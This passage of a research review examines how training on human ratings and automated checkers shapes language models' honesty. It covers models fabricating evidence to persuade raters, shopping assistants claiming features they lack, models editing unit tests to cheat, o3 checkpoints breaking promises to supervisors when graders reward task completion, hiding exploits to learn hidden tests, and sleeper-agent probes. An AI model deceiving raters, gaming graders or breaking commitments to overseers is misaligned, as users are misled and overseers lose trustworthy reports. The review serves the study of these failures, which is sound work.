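In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

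For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of answers and arguments from that task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they studied how their raters checked programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

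They then asked people to judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, before and after the training. Thirty-five native English speakers had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

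| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong answers were. In the first row, raters did worse than chance. On programs, raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, spending slightly longer on each one (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

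According to the raters' comments, the model before training sometimes argued for both answers at once or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its argument consistent. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied on their own tests. In one case the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the rater wrote.

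### The same models trained on correct answers

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the accurate reward, given only for the correct choice in the reading task and for passing every test in the programming task. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often than they had after the original training.

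This is the closest test of ratings against outcomes, because only the reward changed. But in the programming task, both rewards came from running tests. A program could satisfy one by handling two easy cases, while the other tested many more. The first has the same weakness as a hurried rater, although no person rates the program.

In the reading task, the accurate reward did not depend on the model's argument, so the model was not trained to argue well. Raters generally found its arguments unconvincing and tended to say they were unsure. The model may therefore have misled them less because it was less persuasive, without becoming more honest.

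### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments and reran part of the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could only score how plausible the argument sounded. The code also cut the passages given to the language model to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these shortened passages insufficient to determine the answer. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

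They then repaired the experiment with Chatbot Arena preferences by giving both models the full passage, switching to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

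According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that it had limited the information on purpose, since real raters often cannot check a long text either. That is true of some raters, but a rater who never sees the passage is an extreme case, and the original paper doesn't mention that the reward models never saw it.

In the repaired experiment, the reward model still learned from human preferences, yet training made the answers more accurate. The raters it learned from were presumably no better than before, but the grader could now see the evidence and the language model could find the right answer. Whether a reward favours the truth therefore depends less on whether it comes from people than on whether whoever assigns it can check the answer.

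Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the study's code shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The rise in raters' errors on programs from 31.3% to 45.7% is less doubtful than the reading results, but it was measured with ten students, and the model's reward was not a human rating.

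### Claims that part from the model's answers about them

A model that misleads a rater may believe its own mistake, or it may be indifferent to the truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by comparing a model's claims with its beliefs. Their title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard to whether it is true.

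They tested shopping assistants based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction. Each scenario offered three products, of which the user could see only the prices. The user wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's private information about the cheapest product either confirmed the feature, ruled it out or didn't mention it. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed. For Llama-3-8B, the share of scenarios in which it claimed that the product had the feature was:

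| Assistant's private information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The other model changed similarly. One user asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. Before training, the assistant replied that the information did not include the panel type for two of them. After training, it said that those two could offer deeper blacks and a wider viewing angle.

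To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $p$ is this probability, $y$ is 1 if the assistant claims that the feature is present and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ is the correlation between them. Suppose an assistant is certain that half of the products have the feature and that the other half lack it. If it reports this accurately, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for 60% of the products that lack it, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5, although its belief hasn't changed.

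After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models claimed a feature was present much more often, even when they gave it a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it. Similarly, the activations of the collapsed models trained on verifiable rewards still separated true goals from false ones, though the models' verdicts did not.

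The evidence here is weaker, because the probability of an answer token is still an output. RLHF may have changed how the model talks to customers without changing how it answers multiple-choice questions. The information was also in the prompt, so the model's "belief" mostly reflects whether it read a product description correctly. The user had no opinion about the television for the model to imitate. The reward favoured good news, so the experiment supports a shift towards what people like to hear rather than what they believe.

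The index is hard to interpret when the truth never varies. Liang and colleagues also applied it to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on scenarios in which the product always had a flaw, and got 0.952 and 0.987. If a model believes the product is flawed every time, $p$ hardly varies, and the correlation can be near zero even for an honest model. The correlations printed beside these values, −0.48 and −0.13, also don't match them, though −0.048 and −0.013 would.

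RLHF also increased *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios. An example is mentioning a fund's past returns but leaving out its risks. Before RLHF, paltering was about as harmful to buyers' decisions as making unsupported claims. Afterwards, its estimated harm nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language measured. Human annotators agreed only slightly about when such language was present, so these figures are less firm than those for false claims about features. A truth probe applied sentence by sentence could miss paltering, because each sentence can be true.

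### The fall on TruthfulQA

Older results on question sets point the same way, but they do not isolate the effect of the reward. Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's public set of comparisons, collected to make assistants more helpful and harmless. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular errors, fell by 25% on average. Most of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, before any reinforcement learning. Human raters had chosen those responses, but the models learned them by imitation.

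The same models became more *sycophantic*, meaning that they agreed with users regardless of the facts. Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about groups of people. Their rate of agreement rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8 over training, and supervised fine-tuning again contributed most to the increase. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more likely to accept whatever a user claimed. These results are from 2024 and the models had at most seven billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how current models score.

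Training on human approval can make a model's statements less truthful when graders cannot check its answers. The shopping assistants are the clearest example. If the grader has the evidence, as in the repaired reading task, training on human preferences can raise accuracy. Some of the truthfulness lost in ordinary RLHF comes from fine-tuning the model to imitate approved answers, and reinforcement learning against a checker would not avoid that loss if it followed the same fine-tuning.

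### Approval and truth in the activations

Wen and colleagues made one attempt to examine their models' activations. They adapted a probe that other researchers had built to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The original probe uses the direction given by the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" in answer to whether the model is a helpful AI. It had detected sleeper agents' flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small trained network and tried many settings, but on their own models the probe did hardly better than guessing.

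This failure doesn't show that the models had stopped representing which programs were correct. The probe was trained on a question about helpfulness, and it may have worked on sleeper agents because those models represent their trained misbehaviour very strongly. A 7-billion-parameter model may also write a wrong program without representing it as wrong. A probe trained on correct and incorrect programs, as in the Countdown study, would have been a better test, especially if fitted both before and after RLHF.

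In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning alone, and after all the stages their developers apply. For each version, they found a truth direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions were highly similar across the versions of each model, and the original model's direction could also be used to change the trained model's judgements of truth.

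The method can detect changes, since the direction that separates harmful requests, which a model should refuse, from harmless ones differed between the original and trained models. The original model's refusal direction had only a limited effect in the trained model. Du and colleagues also copied activations between the two models while the models judged whether statements were true. Activations from the original model almost always worked in the trained one, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

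These results are evidence against the idea that post-training erases or rotates a model's truth direction. But the test statements were simple facts, such as which country a city is in. People get such facts right, so the model's own belief would usually match the human view it imitates. The direction Du and colleagues found may therefore represent either one or a mixture of both, and post-training could have changed the mixture without affecting the result.

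The salience of truth can also change while its direction stays similar. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements stay 10 units apart, while the distance between answers that raters would like and answers they would dislike grows from 5 units to 20. The truth direction is the same as before, and a probe trained on labels would detect it just as well. But a label-free method that looks for the largest split would switch from finding truth to finding approval. Label-free methods already returned planted opinions in models with no post-training, so this would strengthen an existing tendency.

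To test for such an increase, an experimenter would have to measure agreement with the user separately from truth. Users are usually right, so the experimenter would have to pair both true and false claims equally often with users who believe them and users who doubt them. The experimenter could then compare how strongly the activations separate true from false, and agreement from disagreement, in the original model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after training on ratings.

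Li and colleagues found that most of the change in agreement happened in the middle stage. In the study of posters' social status, the first change also appeared at that stage. But social status differs from agreement with a user, and neither finding shows that reinforcement learning on ratings amplifies agreement relative to truth.

The experiments give little support to the claim that training on human ratings makes a prediction of approval more salient in a model's representations than the model's own belief. Models can still represent simple truths in much the same way after training that includes human preferences. Neither Du and colleagues' comparison nor Wen and colleagues' probe measured a prediction of approval, so neither can show whether it became more salient.

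## Tool feedback and the model of the grader

Developers also train models as *agents*, which can run code or search the web while they work on a task. A training episode usually goes like this:

1. The model reads the task, reasons in writing and produces a tool call, such as a short program or a search query.
2. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the text.
3. The model reads the result and continues, often with more calls, until it gives a final answer.
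4. An automatic test scores the answer, and an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces what the model wrote in the better episodes.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. ReTool lets a model run code over several turns, and ToRL lets it find its own ways of using tools. The reward can be a single pass or fail. *MATCH* (2026) notes that it can also give partial credit for choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments correctly.

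### Tool results and the final reward

Tool results and rewards connect a model to the world in different ways. Suppose a model remembers the order of a library function's arguments from before a new version changed it. Its call fails, the error message shows the new order, and the second call works. The error message corrected the mistake in this episode but did not change the weights, so the model would make the same wrong call in a new episode.

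Only the reward changes the weights, and a pass-or-fail reward is the same whether the model remembers the order or looks it up. Training could therefore improve the model's memory, or it could teach the model to use the tool and leave its memory unchanged.

Training on outcomes seems to increase both unnecessary and useful tool use. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained models on maths problems with verifiable rewards, and their tool calls kept increasing beyond the paper's estimate of the most a correct solution could need. According to *AdaSearch* (2025), Search-R1, a model trained with a search tool and outcome rewards, searched on every question, even when its own knowledge was enough. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), tool use on Countdown rose from less than one call per attempt to about one, and accuracy improved.

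By contrast, *MMSearch-R1* (2025) found that a model trained to search answered more questions correctly without searching. In *Tool-to-Self* (2026), the accuracy a model gained from using image tools peaked at 0.064 early in training and then fell to 0.036, which suggests that the model had learned to do some of the tools' work itself.

A model that calls a tool may not use the result. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) points out that the usual rewards don't measure whether a model's reasoning depends on what it retrieved, so the model can search just to confirm a guess.

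The kind of tool also matters, because a program returns the result of a computation, while a search mostly returns what people have written. In April 2026, a search on the unit distance conjecture would have found articles calling it plausible. Learning to trust search results would have moved a model towards the experts' mistaken view.

### When a tool contradicts memory

Deferring to a tool can be the best policy even for a model with a good memory. Suppose the model remembers the right answer to 85% of questions, the tool returns the right answer to 95%, and their errors are independent. Only the tool is right on about 14% of questions (0.95 × 0.15), and only the memory is right on about 4% (0.05 × 0.85). When exactly one of them is right, it is the tool 77% of the time. If the model can't tell which one is right, an outcome reward would teach it to follow the tool.

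Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how much 14 models defer to tools. They let each model call a tool, replaced the relevant part of the result with a plausible falsehood, and checked whether the falsehood appeared in the final answer. They separately analyzed the questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

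| Tool | Adopted the false result, all questions | Adopted it on questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, abandoned 33–40% of their correct answers on a subset of the search questions.

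Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked each model for its best guess before showing it a tool result whose correctness they controlled. When a wrong tool result contradicted a correct guess, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept the guess in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. They followed a correct tool result in 86.0–93.1% of cases. Because the prompt required a guess, the models may have had little confidence in some of the answers they abandoned. The researchers checked 120 responses by hand, and none mentioned the disagreement.

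Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. A 70-billion-parameter model in the same study kept 21% of its correct answers, and Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026), which gave agents a trained neural network as a tool, reports that stronger agents copied its output more completely.

A sensible model would defer less when it is surer of its answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, express this in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. If $\eta$ is the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer before using the tool, and $\nu$ is the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, the revised value is

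$$\rho=\eta+\lambda(\nu-\eta),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the authority the model gives the tool. With a starting probability of 0.9, tool support of 0.6 and $\lambda=0.5$, the revised probability is 0.79. When the tool's expected support is weaker than the model's own, the best $\lambda$ is zero.

The models didn't follow that rule. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, tool use turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of the cases where the model's prior support was stronger, and in 0.5% of the others. Part of this gap is statistical, because a model that starts out confident and right has more room to get worse. When the researchers shuffled the sizes of the changes among comparable questions, 10.2% of answers still went from right to wrong, compared with 15.3% in the real data.

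They also gave models the same misleading clue in different forms. When presented as a tool result, the clue overturned 49.8% of confident correct answers on average. Adding an instruction that limited the clue's authority cut this to 19.1%.

A model's remembered answer sometimes remains in its activations. Varlamov and colleagues found the model's own correct answer near the top of its internal ranking in two of four model families, while the model followed the tool's wrong answer. In Yang and colleagues' study, probes separated true from false code results with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000. But the researchers had multiplied or divided each number by a random factor, so the probes may have detected odd-looking numbers rather than falsehood. The written reasoning is clearer evidence of a conflict. When two Qwen models adopted false code results, they mentioned a problem in their reasoning in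 88–96% of cases and the correct value in 64–73%.

Most of this evidence describes finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the deference comes from training with tools. Yang and colleagues ran one before-and-after test, using GRPO to reward correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Adoption of false results fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in one model and rose in two others, from 68.8% to 71.3% and from 67.2% to 68.1%. At that scale, the reward had little effect on how much the models trusted false results.

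### Memory against evidence in a small world

Nobody knows how strong a pre-trained model's remembered beliefs are, or how far a given piece of evidence should shift them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the chest has changed and only a hammer opens it. The message after a failed key is the same in both cases. The correct probability that the chest has changed is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

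A scripted player generated the games, choosing the hammer with exactly these probabilities, and the models learned to do the same. The researchers then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. When only one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once the chance that the chest has changed exceeds about 44%.

| Failures of the key | Chance that the chest has changed | Model's choice of the hammer before GRPO | After GRPO |
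|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Training moved each choice towards the better bet and away from the correct probability, rather than favouring memory or evidence in general. A model's answers may therefore reflect its internal estimate less accurately after outcome training than before, although Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not probe the activations.

They then made the timely switch rarer in the training games. When it appeared in at most one of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and GRPO cut the already small probability the models gave it by a quarter to a half. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run would learn the switch, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. If the same threshold held for contested claims, a model that answered them truthfully 2% of the time would need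 about 235 groups of eight answers. The threshold is specific to this puzzle world, but learning probably depends on rare successes in other settings too.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A checker might also strengthen a third signal, the model's prediction of the grader's verdict. As the earlier arithmetic showed, following this prediction can earn more reward than telling the truth when the checker's errors are predictable. This is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

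*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. It defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning* to teach a model the grader's preference. This method trains a model to predict invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, that treat a false claim as fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader preferred but never showed a model acting on that preference. The preferences concerned harmless choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list in one line (a "comprehension") or with a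 loop.

Planting one preference was not enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader $G$ prefers style $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. The second copy learned the reverse. The grader's influence is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

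$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

If the copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions could make a model write more of them regardless of its goals, but both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel. The researchers also matched the amount of text about each authority. They used a fictional EU regulation as a control because the model had little reason to follow it. Comparisons without the grader showed whether later models had simply become more responsive to any planted preference.

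To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to its weak training.

### What changed during o3's training

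Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

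The researchers also used documents to plant beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

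Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence that outcome training can make models act more on what they believe about the grader. But they come from one production run and mostly short coding tasks, and a choice like which quotation marks to use has no true answer. The experiments also put what the grader rewards in conflict with what users and developers want, not with what the model itself estimates to be true.

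These results also leave open whether the late checkpoint cared more about the grader or recalled facts about it more easily. In one published example, it remembered which quotation marks the grader preferred but not which ones the leadership preferred. Easier recall would still be a kind of greater salience, even if the model's priorities had not changed.

Højmark and colleagues cite evidence about activations from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Probes of Claude Fable 5 showed that it represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and this difference grew during training. Pushing its activations along a grader-related direction changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the direction plays a causal role. Højmark and colleagues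 also cite an evaluation in which a model hid exploits in its submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

### Whether training under a checker reaches ordinary questions

*RL creates split personas*, a 2026 LessWrong post, explains the same behaviour differently. It argues that rewarding a model for cheating in one environment causes two updates, a general one ("cheating is fine") and a conditional one ("cheating is fine in situations like this"). Training in other environments cancels much of the general update, but part of the conditional one survives. The model ends up with different habits and working beliefs in different contexts.

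The post's main example concerns whether an agent is on the real internet. Suppose some training environments reward hacking and none penalise the agent for reaching real systems. In those environments, the agent never gets reward for concluding "this is real, so I should stop", but it does for concluding "this is a simulation". The agent might then judge the same environment correctly when asked about it directly but wrongly while working on a task. More generally, the post claims that acting on whichever belief is most useful in each context gets as much reward as holding correct beliefs throughout, and may be easier to learn.

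If that is right, this kind of split could lead a model to repeat the consensus outside the checked fields, as in the 100-claims example. A probe fitted in one setting could then be misleading about the other.

The post reports no new experiments. It contrasts its split-persona account with "grader pleasing", which it takes to mean a single persona that works out what each grader wants. It argues that a model trained to give one-token answers whenever a prompt contains the word "banana" probably doesn't imagine a grader with that preference. It concedes that each account may be correct for different behaviour, and that split personas don't explain why models mention graders more as training goes on.

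In a reply, one of the reward-seeking study's researchers agrees with much of this but says that reasoning about graders seems to raise reward even when the model isn't misbehaving. The researcher is also unsure what the persona account would have predicted differently in advance. Another reader suggests that the cheating habit builds gradually during a hard task, and reports from informal experience that models in the middle of cheating often answer honestly when asked whether they are doing what they should.

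Existing experiments test the argument only indirectly. In the puzzle games, GRPO usually taught the switch for all of the rules or for none. Of the 210 runs in which the switch was rare to some degree, 138 learned it for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine and 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. However, all nine rules had the same structure and the models were trained only on these games, so this is much more like carrying a habit from one maths problem to the next than from maths to history.

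Yang and colleagues found a sharper difference in ordinary models. Six models adopted false calculation results 40.2% of the time when the results came from their own tool call, but only 1.8% of the time when a user supplied the same numbers. The two situations also differed in whether the model could use tools, and search results showed no such gap. Still, the models treated the same calculation results very differently depending on how they received them, and a test that presented the results in only one way would have missed this.
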